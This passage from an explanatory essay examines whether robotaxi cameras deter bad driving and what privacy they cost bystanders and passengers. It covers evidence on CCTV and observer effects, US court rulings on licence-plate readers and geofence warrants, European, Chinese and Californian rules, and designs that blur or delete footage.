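| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 (0.95–1.16) | −5%, not significant |
| Disorder | 5 | 0.99 (0.85–1.16) | +1%, not significant |

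The pattern fits deterrence theory, because a car thief can choose another time or place, while someone in a fight outside a pub is unlikely to notice a camera. The thief doesn't usually seem to move nearby, since only 6 of the 50 studies that checked found signs of this, according to the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*. Speeding on an open road is also a choice, but a driver who misses a red light while texting hasn't made a choice that a camera could influence.

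The most relevant comparison for robotaxis is between active CCTV, where someone watches the footage live, and passive CCTV, where the footage is stored in case anyone needs it later, much as a robotaxi operator stores street video. Active schemes had an effect size of 1.17, or about 15% less crime. Passive schemes had an effect size of 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.08. Taken at face value, that interval rules out a reduction much larger than 7% and is compatible with no reduction.

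Schemes with live monitoring may have differed in other ways. For example, none of the British schemes evaluated in the review was purely passive, and British schemes had larger effects than average. Cameras also worked best when combined with several other measures, such as better lighting or guards, which together reduced crime by 34%. Cameras alone reduced it by about 8%, which wasn't quite statistically significant. Piza and colleagues advise against using CCTV as a stand-alone measure, and a robotaxi that records but never reports would be one.

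Even when staff monitored cameras live, they couldn't always act on what they saw. Gaffney and colleagues describe an evaluation of 13 English schemes in which control-room staff often had no direct line to the police. Without one, staff who saw a crime could only dial 999, like any other caller.

### What people notice and get used to

A camera can only influence people who are aware of it. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food*, which tested the effect on dogs, attributes some of the variation in the human experiments to how closely people attended to the eyes, and some to whether being watched could have real consequences for them. <br>

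People also get used to being watched. One study that Northover lists found that pictures of eyes made people more generous only when shown briefly. The coffee-room experiment didn't find that the effect wore off, but its picture changed every week, alternating between eyes and flowers. A driver in San Francisco may pass several Waymos on the way to work, and they look the same every day. If seeing them does make drivers more careful, the effect should be strongest in cities where the service has just opened.

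Making people more aware of a camera can also backfire. *Behind the yellow sticker* reports a trial that randomly gave some police officers a bright sticker to draw attention to their body cameras. According to Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues in *Body-worn camera footage analysis of use-of-force encounters*, officers with the sticker used force more often than officers whose cameras had none. The increase was larger when the officers had started the encounter. *Behind the yellow sticker* concludes that pointing out a camera without explaining its purpose can aggravate people. A driver who already dislikes robotaxis might react to a recording notice in the same way.

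### Cameras in a driver's own car

A camera in a driver's own car is hard to miss, at least at first. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, researchers at Virginia Tech put cameras and sensors in about 100 cars around Washington, DC, for roughly a year. The recordings contained plenty of aggressive driving, fatigue and traffic violations, so the researchers concluded that the drivers soon disregarded the equipment.

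That is good evidence that a camera doesn't turn people into model drivers, but weaker evidence that they behaved better at first and then relapsed, because the researchers had no recordings from before the cameras arrived. A better design would start with a hidden speed logger, with the volunteer's consent, and add the visible camera some weeks later. The trials with truck drivers also lacked a period of recording without a visible camera, and their clear improvements came when supervisors coached the drivers.

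A dashcam might change its owner's driving for a different reason. The owner bought it for evidence of who was at fault in a crash, and the footage will be just as good as evidence against the owner. Most of the South Korean volunteers with the dashcam app said it had made them more law-abiding, but they were also using it to report other drivers.

Comparing drivers with and without dashcams would not settle the question, because careful drivers may be more likely to buy one. People who have just had a crash may also be more likely to buy one, and their claims would probably fall the next year anyway. An insurer could avoid both problems by offering free dashcams to 20,000 customers, giving a random half theirs immediately, and comparing the two groups' claims before the rest received theirs.

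### How people drive around driverless cars

The speeding drivers in Waymo's surveys were close enough for one of its cars to measure their speed, so the car's presence didn't stop them from speeding. It may have slowed some of them down, but the surveys didn't measure speeds on the same streets without a Waymo car there.

Many of those drivers had little time to react. Two cars approaching each other at 30 mph close the gap at about 27 metres per second, so a driver who recognises an oncoming Waymo at 100 metres passes it less than four seconds later. A driver stuck behind one has much longer to notice it and think about the cameras.

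Some drivers may even behave worse around automated cars. In a field test described in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni et al., 2022), people pulled out into smaller gaps in front of a recognisable automated car than in front of an ordinary one. They also left less room after overtaking it. Hearing good things about the car's abilities made them bolder. This is a reasonable response to a car that will always brake, and Soni and colleagues warned that drivers might exploit it.

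Drivers can also copy the cars around them. *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (Gouy et al., 2014) describes a simulator study in which people followed the vehicle ahead more closely when automated vehicles in the next lane kept very short gaps. A robotaxi that leaves generous gaps might have the opposite effect.

So a difference in driving near robotaxis wouldn't show the cameras' effect. If traffic behind a Waymo is slower, the Waymo may be holding it up. Drivers may also cut in on it more often despite feeling watched, because the gap in front of it is too tempting.

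### An experiment with a notice on the car

An operator could separate the cameras from the driving style by changing only what other drivers know. Every car in the trial would have the same sensors and software, and a random draw each morning would decide which sign it carried on the back:

- no sign
- a sign of the same size and colour with the company's phone number
- a sign saying that the car records the traffic around it
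- a sign saying that the operator sends dangerous driving to the police, in a city where it really does

The phone-number sign controls for the possibility that any large sign might make drivers pay attention. The difference between the phone-number and recording signs would measure the observer effect, and the difference between the recording and reporting signs would measure what an explicit threat of a penalty adds. The cars' driving style would not affect these comparisons because it is the same in all four groups.

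The car's sensors could measure the results, such as how closely the driver behind follows, how often people cut in, and how fast they go after overtaking. Oncoming drivers couldn't read a sign on the back, so the trial would leave them out. The operator wouldn't need to store number plates for any of this.

Suppose 10% of drivers behind a robotaxi follow dangerously closely, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 9%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, each group would need

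$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.09 \times 0.91)}{(0.10 - 0.09)^2} \approx 13{,}500$$

drivers. Drivers behind the same car on the same day share its routes and its weather, so they tell the researchers less than the same number of unrelated drivers would. If each car meets 100 following drivers a day and their behaviour is slightly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.02, the number triples to about 40,000. That is 400 days of driving by one car for each sign, or 16 days for a fleet of 100 cars with all four signs.

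Two weeks would be too short to show whether drivers get used to the signs, so the trial should run for several months. But a longer trial would bring back the problem from Rialto. Drivers who had read the reporting sign might start being careful around every Waymo, including those without a sign, which would shrink the difference between the groups even if the signs worked. The researchers could check for this by tracking how people drove around the unsigned cars over time and comparing that with driving around Waymos in a similar city where none carried a sign.

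## What people lose when the street is recorded

A robotaxi that records the traffic around it records everyone on the street, and most of them are doing nothing wrong. They lose very little from a few seconds of video if nobody looks at it again. They lose more when someone combines it with other video, searches it years later or misreads it, or when they change lawful plans because they expect this to happen.

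### Following one car through many cameras

Anyone with enough dated pictures of a car could work out where its owner lives and works, though a single picture reveals little. With the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robotaxis on 3,000 km of street, someone who drives 20 km a day to work and back would pass six or seven robotaxis a day. If the cameras could read the plate 60% of the time, the operator would have about four sightings a day, each with a time and a place. Within a month, the operator could work out the driver's usual route and notice any day when the car went somewhere else.

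Parked cars are even easier to record, because they stay put while the fleet goes by. If the robotaxis average 20 km/h, six or seven pass any given spot each hour. The chance that at least one of them reads the plate of a car parked for an hour outside a clinic is then

$$1 - e^{-0.6 \times 20/3} \approx 0.98$$

or 98%. The same fleet would have only about 3% of red-light offences in view. The 98% is too high for a car with another parked close behind it, which could hide the plate from every robotaxi that passed. Even so, the fleet would be far better at recording where people park than at catching an offence that lasts two seconds.

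This assumes that the operator reads every plate and keeps the results, and there is no sign that any operator does. Pedestrians are harder to follow, because following them takes facial recognition or a person watching the video. But if a camera films someone getting out of a parked car, the plate may be enough to identify them.

### Old footage and new purposes

Waymo's cars film the street to drive. The company has also used the recordings to advertise the cars' reactions, study other drivers' speeding, and answer police warrants. Using data beyond its original purpose is called function creep. Each new use can have a good reason, so there may be no obvious point at which to object. General Motors promoted its Smart Driver programme as a way to become a safer driver, and insurers allegedly used the data to set prices.

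Axios' *Watch out for self-driving cars* (2019) warned that driverless cars were storing images of everything around them, with no concrete rules on how companies could use the images and no clear limit on who might see them. Bruce Schneier's *Self-Driving Car Video Footage* (2025) predicted that the rules for using and reusing such video would be "a continuing source of debate".

The longer a company keeps video, the harder it is to predict what someone will do with it. MOIA may keep unblurred test-drive video for up to 15 years. It says it can't find a specific person in its database, but software written in 2035 might be able to find that person in video filmed in 2026.

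The law can also change after footage is recorded. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed public comments to California's regulator about robotaxis in San Francisco. One commenter said that the Sacramento police had passed surveillance data to states that could prosecute people seeking abortions, and feared that a moving network of cameras would make this worse. Old footage of a clinic visit could be used in a custody dispute or help someone find the patient, even though new criminal laws generally can't punish something that was legal when it was filmed.

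### Errors, and employees who look

A driver who is wrongly fined receives a letter and can appeal, but nobody notifies the owner when a search of old footage identifies the wrong car. If software misreads a B on a license plate as an 8, it may place someone's car outside a building the owner has never visited, and the owner may never learn why the police took an interest.

In a city with a million drivers like the commuter above, the fleet would read four million plates a day. If one reading in a thousand were wrong, that would produce 4,000 false sightings a day. Many would match no registered car, or a car of a different make from the one photographed, and a simple check would remove them. The rest would stay in the database, indistinguishable from the true sightings.

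Employees can also misuse accurate footage. In April 2023 Reuters reported, based on interviews with former Tesla employees, that staff had shared recordings from customers' cars on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One recording showed a naked man approaching a car, and another showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla had told customers that camera recordings were anonymous, but several former employees said the software they used could show where a recording was made.

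Those cars belonged to private owners, who had at least chosen to buy a car with cameras, unlike the man and the child. Tesla employed people to look at the images because it needed hand-labelled examples for its driving software, and robotaxi developers do similar work.

A scheme for reporting bad drivers would need many more people to look at street video. Human review is the best protection against false accusations, but every reviewer can gossip about a clip or copy it. The earlier estimate for common offences such as speeding was 120,000 hours of review.

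### Who gets filmed most

Robotaxis cluster where the passengers are, so people in the centre of a city would lose much more privacy than people in the outskirts. In the earlier example of a clustered fleet, the cameras have about 12.5% of the central streets in view at any moment, but 0.8% of the rest. Someone who spends an hour a day outdoors would be in view for about seven and a half minutes in the centre and about 30 seconds in the outskirts.

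Robotaxis film people who live near the places where the cars wait and charge, whether or not those people can afford the rides. Almost half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were without a rider, and Nordhoff quotes a San Franciscan who was tired of cars "driving around our neighborhood all day and all night". The cars also go where paying customers go, so they probably film a lot of office workers and people going out to dinner. That may make the filming look fairer than police surveillance, which tends to concentrate on places where police expect crime.

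Exposure also depends on how people live. Someone who sleeps on the pavement is in view whenever a robotaxi passes and can't go indoors to avoid it, while someone with a private garage can drive out behind tinted windows.

### The argument that streets are already public

Defenders of the cameras can reply that nobody has much privacy on a street anyway. Neighbours have always been able to see who comes and goes, and people in the United States have a constitutional right to film in public. Cameras are also already common. *Dashcam Witness* (Kim, Park and Lee, 2020) reports that more than 60% of South Korean drivers had adopted dashcams, which the law there requires in buses and taxis. About a million Russians had one too. Between dashcams, doorbells, shop cameras and phones, a person walking through Seoul may already appear in dozens of recordings.

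On one view, people lost their privacy on the street years ago, so one more camera takes little from them and might identify a driver who runs them over. Banning robotaxi footage would then give up that benefit to protect privacy they no longer have.

But those dozens of recordings belong to dozens of people. Kim and colleagues describe how people who need video of a crash post on a local forum to ask whether anyone's dashcam caught it. Each owner can ignore the request, and many will have recorded over the video. The researchers surveyed 1,090 people in South Korea, China and Russia, and found that helping others and seeing justice done were stronger motives for sharing than money. A man trying to trace his former wife through strangers' dashcams would probably fail.

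A robotaxi operator holds the recordings of its whole fleet. In Chandler, the detective needed only one warrant to one company to search the video from every van in the area. The fleet also drives down residential streets that have no public CCTV, and nobody can know in advance where its cameras will be. One of the San Francisco commenters wrote, "There is no way to escape them".

The number of cameras matters less than who holds the recordings and how easily they can search them. Robotaxis can therefore pose a different kind of privacy risk from private dashcams, but they don't always. An operator that blurred faces and plates and deleted everything within a day would know less about people's movements than a city with plate readers on its main roads. A dashcam company that uploaded every customer's video to its own servers would have much the same power as a robotaxi operator. Waymo doesn't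 seem to run a searchable archive of plates, but it could probably build one without adding cameras.

### Inside the car

Passengers choose to get in, but they may not realise what they have agreed to. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University and has ridden in Waymos, told NPR that being in a car with nobody else "makes you think it's private". The cameras are small and easy to forget. In a taxi, the driver's presence reminds passengers that someone can hear them.

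Schneier pointed out in the same report that an operator whose car comes back with slashed seats will want to see who did it. A taxi driver would tell passengers having sex in the back to stop, and many Uber drivers already film the back seat. These are good reasons for some supervision, but a taxi driver who looks in the mirror has no recording to show a colleague a week later.

Alessandro Acquisti, an MIT professor, doubted that passengers are fully told how companies use the data. He also rejected the idea that companies have to monitor people at all, saying that engineers could build existing privacy-preserving technology into the cars. Schneier's example is compatible with this, since an operator needs to see who slashed the seats only after finding them slashed. It has no similar reason to keep video of passengers who did no damage.

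Consent is weaker still for people who didn't order the ride. The account holder accepts the terms in an app, but a friend who gets in later may never have seen them. Few people have had to decide which terms they would accept. A Pew survey cited by Michigan Public found that only 5% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car. In the same survey, 71% said they would feel uncomfortable in one, though that may be more from fear of a crash than concern about privacy.

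### What people say about the cameras

Nordhoff analysed 325 comments about robotaxis that San Franciscans sent to the regulator between February 2020 and August 2023. Most came from people who encountered the cars as pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers. Some commenters called the cars a "surveillance state" or objected to "autonomous camera turrets". One complained that the companies treated residents' privacy as an unexploited resource.

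A keyword count found 42 sentences about data privacy, compared with 76 about dangerous encounters with the cars and 52 about traffic, so privacy was a substantial complaint but not the main one. The count is crude because it included only sentences with at least two words from a list. It found no complaints about robotaxis driving illegally, although several of the quoted comments are about this. People who write to a regulator tend to have strong opinions, so the comments are a poor guide to how many residents minded the cameras.

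Owners of cars with cameras seem much less worried. For *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 people who regularly drove partly automated cars, 12 of them Teslas. Thirteen had no privacy worries specific to the car. Fifteen compared the car with phones and other technology that already collected their data, and 14 said they trusted the manufacturer. "Maybe I should be but I'm not", one man said about being worried.

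The researchers interpret this as resignation, in which people would like more control over their data but don't believe they can get it. They think companies encourage this attitude. Some interviewees may instead have decided that the car was worth the loss of privacy. Several justified the camera that watched the driver by saying that the car needed to see the road, but that is a reason to have a camera facing the road.

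The interviewees drove their own cars, so the interviews don't show what robotaxi passengers think. They show even less about people on the pavement, who get none of the benefits that the owners were weighing. One interviewee, a privacy researcher, did worry about those people. When parked, her Tesla stored images of anyone who came close, and she didn't think passers-by understood this.

*Self-driving cars and data collection* (Bloom, Tan and colleagues, 2017) is the most useful survey of people filmed without choosing to be. According to Nordhoff's summary, people were least uncomfortable with a driverless car capturing images and most uncomfortable with one tracking vehicles. This distinction is sensible and fits the argument about dashcams, since people can accept that a car has to film them and still object to a company working out where they have been.

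### Reading about terrorism after Snowden

The chilling effect that privacy advocates warn about is hard to prove, because nobody records which meetings people stay away from. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar now at York University in Toronto, found a way to measure it by looking at what people read.

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney tracked monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects from a government list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Reading these articles was legal, and there was little evidence that anyone had got into trouble for it.

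To separate the effect of the disclosures from any long-term rise or fall in readership, Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. For the strictest test, he kept only the 30 articles that 415 online raters considered most likely to raise privacy worries, and compared them with articles on related but less sensitive subjects.

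| Articles | Fall in views in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 sensitive articles about terrorism | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies | 19%, not significant |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | 2%, not significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

If traffic to the terrorism articles had changed as it did across the rest of Wikipedia, they would have kept 85% of their readers instead of 74%. That leaves an unexplained loss of about 13% of their expected views. The figure for security agencies looks close to the one for terrorism, but it falls to 7% after correcting for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the last, while the terrorism figure stays at 25%.

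This is good evidence that something put readers off, but the Snowden disclosures are not the only possible cause. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have drawn unusually many people to articles about terrorism, and some of the later fall in readership could be that interest fading. Everyone could hear about the surveillance, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Views of the terrorism articles kept declining after June 2013 only if the article on Hamas is left out. Penney had good reason to exclude it, because two wars in Gaza had greatly increased its traffic, but that increase also shows how much the news affects what people read.

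Other research is mixed. Penney cites a study by Marthews and Tucker that found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after the disclosures. Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and the use of the anonymous browser Tor, found that people's behaviour changed but soon changed back. An experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert on the fear of embarrassing disclosures found little chilling effect.

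In *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (Hendrix, 2026), Penney says that he and the legal scholar Danielle Citron more recently found a decline in searches and Wikipedia reading after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. This is closer to the clinic visits that worry critics of street cameras, but it still concerns what people do online. No published study seems to have tested whether anyone has stayed away from a clinic or a march because of driverless cars. The protesters who vandalised Waymos in Los Angeles apparently feared the cameras but came anyway, and news reports would not include anyone who was frightened enough to stay at home.

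### Can the cameras deter only bad driving?

Deterrence theory assumes that drivers weigh the risk of a fine against the time they would save by breaking the rules. Penney thinks that people who feel watched also conform to what they believe the group expects, sometimes without noticing. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, illustrates this with a bus stop where everyone queues, although no law requires it, because people who push in may be scolded. If Penney is right, people near a robotaxi may avoid doing anything that might look odd, even if it is legal.

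In the interview with Hendrix, Penney named four things that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, a personal threat, and the power of whoever is watching. A passing robotaxi observes people, and they can't know how long the operator will keep the video. But the operator has no particular interest in most of them, and Penney's research suggests that people react most when they think someone is targeting them or their group. The effect should therefore be small for most pedestrians and much larger for, say, an immigrant who fears deportation.

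The earlier evidence on unwatched cameras supports the first half of that prediction. CCTV that nobody monitored had little or no measurable effect on crime, and body cameras made no detectable difference in Washington. So recording alone may hardly change good behaviour either. But a small average effect can include a large effect on a few people, and they are the people privacy advocates worry about.

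Cameras may deter some lawful acts more easily than they deter dangerous driving. CCTV worked best in car parks, where thieves can choose another time or place. People often plan a clinic visit or a protest days in advance, so they too have time to decide against it, unlike an inattentive driver.

A fixed speed camera avoids most of this problem. It typically photographs only cars above a set speed, at a place drivers can learn, so a patient driving to a clinic at 25 mph has little reason to think about it. A robotaxi films both the patient and the speeding driver, and neither can tell what the software will keep. The patient would also hear any campaign warning drivers that robotaxis report offences.

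The threat could also discourage good driving. In Taichung, a driver got a ticket for touching the centre line while giving a pedestrian room. Drivers who hear stories like that may pass closer to pedestrians, at least when a robotaxi is behind them. An operator could reduce this risk by reporting only a few unmistakable offences, such as driving the wrong way down a street, but that wouldn't reassure the patient, who wasn't worried about a traffic fine.

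## Laws and designs that limit the use of footage

The patient driving to a clinic needs a limit on how the operator and the police use the video for anything other than penalising bad driving. In the United States, that limit comes mainly from the Constitution and company policy. European and Chinese rules deal with cameras and vehicles more directly. Engineers can also build cars that keep very little footage, which helps even where the law is weak.

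### What the Constitution protects on a public road

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant for a search. But the amendment applies only if what the police did counts as a search. Since 1967, a search has usually meant intruding on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

Under two older rules, police getting a robotaxi's street video would probably not count as a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court decided that this wasn't a search, because a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a journey that anyone could watch. The other rule, the third-party doctrine, comes from 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, and holds that people who give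 information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government. That fits a robotaxi passenger's booking fairly well, but not a driver in the next lane, who never gave the operator anything.

The Court has since limited both rules. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five of the nine justices thought tracking a car by GPS for weeks invaded the driver's privacy, even on public roads. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned a robbery suspect whose phone company had logged his location an average of 101 times a day. The Court decided that getting seven days of those records was a search, even though a private company held them. Before digital technology, police rarely had the resources to follow anyone for long, so people reasonably expected that nobody was compiling a full record of where they went.

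In 2021 a federal appeals court applied *Carpenter* to cameras. Planes working for the Baltimore police had photographed about 90% of the city once a second during daylight, and the contractor kept the pictures for 45 days. Each person appeared as a single pixel. The judges decided, by eight votes to seven, that police needed a warrant because they could follow a pixel to a house and use other records to identify the person. Police could therefore still need a warrant to use an archive of blurred street video if they can follow people through it.

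The most recent case is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union required Google to provide data on phones within 150 metres of it, and Google eventually gave them three names. The Court decided in June that obtaining the data was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours of people's movements. It refused to exempt requests for short periods, partly because police can pick the hours they want from a database that covers everything. But the Court also pointed out that people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, whereas the police in *Knotts* had followed a car on public roads. A robotaxi films only what is visible from the street, so both sides in a dispute over its video could cite *Chatrie*.

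### Licence-plate readers in court

No court seems to have ruled on whether police need a warrant for a robotaxi's street video. The closest cases concern automated licence-plate readers, roadside cameras that photograph every passing plate and store the time and place. Flock Safety, the leading supplier, has about 120,000 of them across the United States.

In May 2026 a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed Melisa Kyle's California plates and looked up her car in Flock's plate-reader database, which showed about 50 sightings in several states over a month. The deputy searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* that Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence on 1 October. Hill accepted that plate readers reveal less than phones do, but objected to police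 being able to catalogue anyone's movements over a long period and use the result whenever convenient.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and in November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, refused to follow it. Lewis wrote that a plate reader gives only a "snapshot" of a car on a public road, and that courts may not speculate about what the technology will do later (Sanders, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, 2026). Most judges have agreed with Lewis. A California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's cameras the day after Hill's decision (Reason, *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras*, 2026).

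Appeals courts may soon settle some of this. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), a federal judge in Virginia upheld Norfolk's cameras. According to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, the judge did so because the cameras don't capture the whole of anyone's movements. The appeal is before the same court that decided the Baltimore case. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has a similar case, which Crocker (2026) describes in *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*.

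Much of the disagreement is about what judges should consider. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, which is suing Norfolk, told The Record that the justices in *Chatrie* looked at what the whole database could reveal, not just at what police took from it. Flock Safety argues in *What the Supreme Court’s Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* that its cameras record vehicles only at certain points on public roads and can't follow anyone indoors.

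Whether police need a warrant to search footage may depend on how dense the cameras are. Wheeler (2026), a crime analyst who was an expert witness in the Norfolk case, argues in *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant* that a city with a camera at every intersection would know as much about people's movements as a phone company. A large robotaxi fleet could come close to that coverage without any pole-mounted cameras.

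### One clip, or a month of sightings

If police ask an operator for a clip of one crash, most judges would probably decide that getting it isn't a search, because the clip shows only a few seconds on a public road and doesn't reveal where anyone goes on other days. A subpoena could then be enough, although Waymo's policy is generally to ask for a warrant or court order. But if the operator kept a searchable archive of everyone's movements, a judge who agreed with Soyfer might decide that getting even a small extract from it is a search.

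A request for footage is harder to defend when police don't know which car they want. The Chandler warrant covered every Waymo van within about a square mile. Like the warrant in *Chatrie*, it named a place and a time but no suspect. The Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the *Chatrie* warrant was specific enough, and that court has now scheduled the argument, according to *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

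Now suppose that police ask for every sighting of one car for a month. With the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, the commuter in the earlier example would have about four readable sightings a day, or more than 80 in a month of working days. That is more than the deputy found for Kyle, and all in one city. If the fleet ran round the clock, a car parked on the street all day would add

$$0.6 \times \frac{20}{3} \times 24 = 96$$

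sightings, close to the 101 a day in *Carpenter*, although they would all show the same place. Police would need a warrant under Hill's reasoning but probably not under Lewis's. Hill's seems the better fit for a fleet this dense, because Lewis relied on plate readers collecting only a small amount of information.

The Constitution restrains the government, so it does little to stop an operator from volunteering its video. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* argues that Flock acts as the government's agent because cities hire it to run their cameras. Waymo films for its own purposes, but an operator that reported offences under a contract with a city would look more like Flock. Without such a contract, people filmed in the street would have to rely on legislation. No American state seems to have passed a law on who may see a driverless car's street video. California's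 crash rule requires companies to keep data, not to limit who sees it. Consumer-privacy laws may restrict some uses, as they did for General Motors, but legislators wrote them mainly to protect customers.

### Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to have a legal ground for recording identifiable people, even in public. This includes recording number plates, because they can be used to identify a person. The organisation must also state its purpose, collect only the data it needs for that purpose, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. A robotaxi operator would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which means showing that it needs the video and that this need outweighs the interests of the people in it.

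The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, advises that a dashcam meant to provide evidence of a crash should not record traffic constantly. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a driver's constant dashcam recording broke data-protection law, but that a court could still use it to settle who had caused a collision. The judges pointed out that a dashcam could instead keep overwriting its memory and save video only after an impact.

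A robotaxi has to film constantly in order to drive, but saving the video to report other drivers would be a new purpose that needs its own justification. EU law also allows an organisation to process data about criminal offences only under official control or with specific legal authorisation. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied that rule to Latvian drivers' penalty points. An operator that kept a list of suspected red-light runners would therefore probably need a national law to authorise it.

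In practice, the regulation is fairly permissive. MOIA, for example, can keep unblurred test-drive video for up to 15 years. Britain kept almost the same rules after leaving the EU, and its police forces still invite the public to send in dashcam video.

### China

China has had specific rules for vehicle data since October 2021. They encourage companies to process data inside the car. If a car has to film people outside it for safety and the company can't get their consent, the company must anonymise the video before sending it out of the car, for example by blurring faces or removing the people from the footage. Exterior video containing faces or number plates counts as "important data", which companies must store in China and can send abroad only after a government security assessment.

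As written, Chinese law protects pedestrians from companies better than anything in American law, but it protects them much less from the state. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when the police need data to investigate a crime, and officials can approve the request instead of a judge. Police in Chinese cities already use many fixed cameras to fine drivers, so they have less need of a robotaxi's recordings.

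### California's speed-camera law

AB 645, a 2023 law, let San Francisco and five other California cities try speed cameras, with limits to protect privacy. As far as feasible, the cameras must photograph only speeding vehicles and avoid identifiable images of other drivers and pedestrians. The photos on a ticket may show only the plate and the rear of the vehicle, and the law bans facial recognition.

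A city has five business days to destroy pictures that show no speeding. It may keep ticket evidence for up to 60 days after the case ends, and administrative records for up to 120 days. Only people running or assessing the programme may use the records, unless a law, court order or subpoena requires disclosure.

Blodgett (2025), in *An Early Analysis of Speed Safety Camera Program Rollout in California*, sets out the fines:

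| Speed | Fine |
|---|---|
| 11–15 mph over the limit | Warning, then $50 |
| 16–25 mph over | $100 |
| 26 mph or more over | $200 |
| 100 mph or more | $500 |

Drivers on low incomes pay half the fine, and the poorest pay a fifth. In San Francisco, the camera company matches each picture to a vehicle, but city staff must approve the ticket. In Oakland, staff told community groups that the police wouldn't get the data and that tickets wouldn't put points on anyone's licence. These assurances helped win unanimous support from the city council.

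The limits can weaken the deterrent. Under the law, a driver who ignores the fine only gets more letters, and rich drivers can just pay, as in New York. Even so, speeding fell sharply at San Francisco's cameras, so strict privacy terms evidently don't stop cameras from deterring speeding.

The limits are also already under pressure. After one month, San Francisco's staff told Blodgett that the data had revealed other safety problems and that they would like to share these findings with more city departments and state agencies. The law prevented them from saying what the problems were. Good motives like theirs are typical of function creep.

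A legislature could copy most of AB 645 for robotaxis, including the fixed fines and the deadlines for deletion, but not the narrow field of view, because a robotaxi has to film in every direction. Any protection for bystanders would have to come from limits on how the footage is used and kept.

### Designs that keep less

Software can blur faces and plates before any video leaves the car. This protects people from curious employees, hackers and later searches, though a dented door or a distinctive coat may still identify someone. The software will also miss some faces and plates; if it missed 1% of a million faces a day, 10,000 would remain visible. Curran and colleagues suggest that cars could go further and reduce each scene to labelled shapes, such as "road" or "person", but they found little research on privacy protections of this kind in vehicles. Blurring every plate would eliminate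 the deterrent to bad driving, but most of it would remain if the software blurred everything except a suspected offender's vehicle.

Short retention protects people against uses that nobody has thought of yet, and not having the data at all is more effective than any warrant requirement. In July 2025 Google moved its users' location history from its servers to their devices, and it says it can no longer answer requests like the one in *Chatrie*.

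For traffic offences, a short limit on how long footage is kept barely weakens deterrence if the car picks out offences as they happen. It weakens deterrence more for hit-and-runs, because a driver who fled and knew of a one-week limit would have to worry about the video for only a week. The Chandler police got their warrant 25 days after the collision, so under that limit Waymo would have deleted the video unless they had first asked the company to preserve it.

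A car could also save video only when its software detects a serious offence. This would keep nearly all ordinary journeys out of the archive, but it would not deter minor offences, which police have little time to pursue. Most flags for very rare offences would be false, so most of the people recorded for them would be innocent, at least until someone reviewed the clips and deleted those saved by mistake.

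### Limits on who may look

Human review protects drivers from the software's mistakes, but it requires an employee to watch the video. It also makes penalties slower and less certain, because each review takes time and staff can check only a limited number of videos.

Reviewers can also make mistakes. R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes an October 2025 crash in Florida in which the driver of a speeding Dodge Durango killed three people and fled. Investigators searched Flock's network and found a black Durango nearby. Its owner, Lindsey Isaacs, spent 13 days in jail before a second team noticed that her car was undamaged. A reviewer who checks only that the picture matches the registration record would make the same mistake, so reviewers should also have to look for signs that it is the wrong car.

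A warrant requirement makes police justify a search to a judge before they carry it out. The Tulsa deputy only had to enter a reason in Flock's system, and according to Reason magazine he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation". Requiring a warrant would weaken deterrence of serious crimes only a little, because police already get warrants for them, as they did in Chandler. For ordinary traffic offences, it would end almost all police searches. The requirement would not restrict clips that the operator sends to police without being asked.

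Operators could also release video in stages, as Google did with location data in *Chatrie*. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 people, then more data on nine of them, and finally the identities of three. A robotaxi operator could supply blurred video first, then unblur only the vehicle police picked out.

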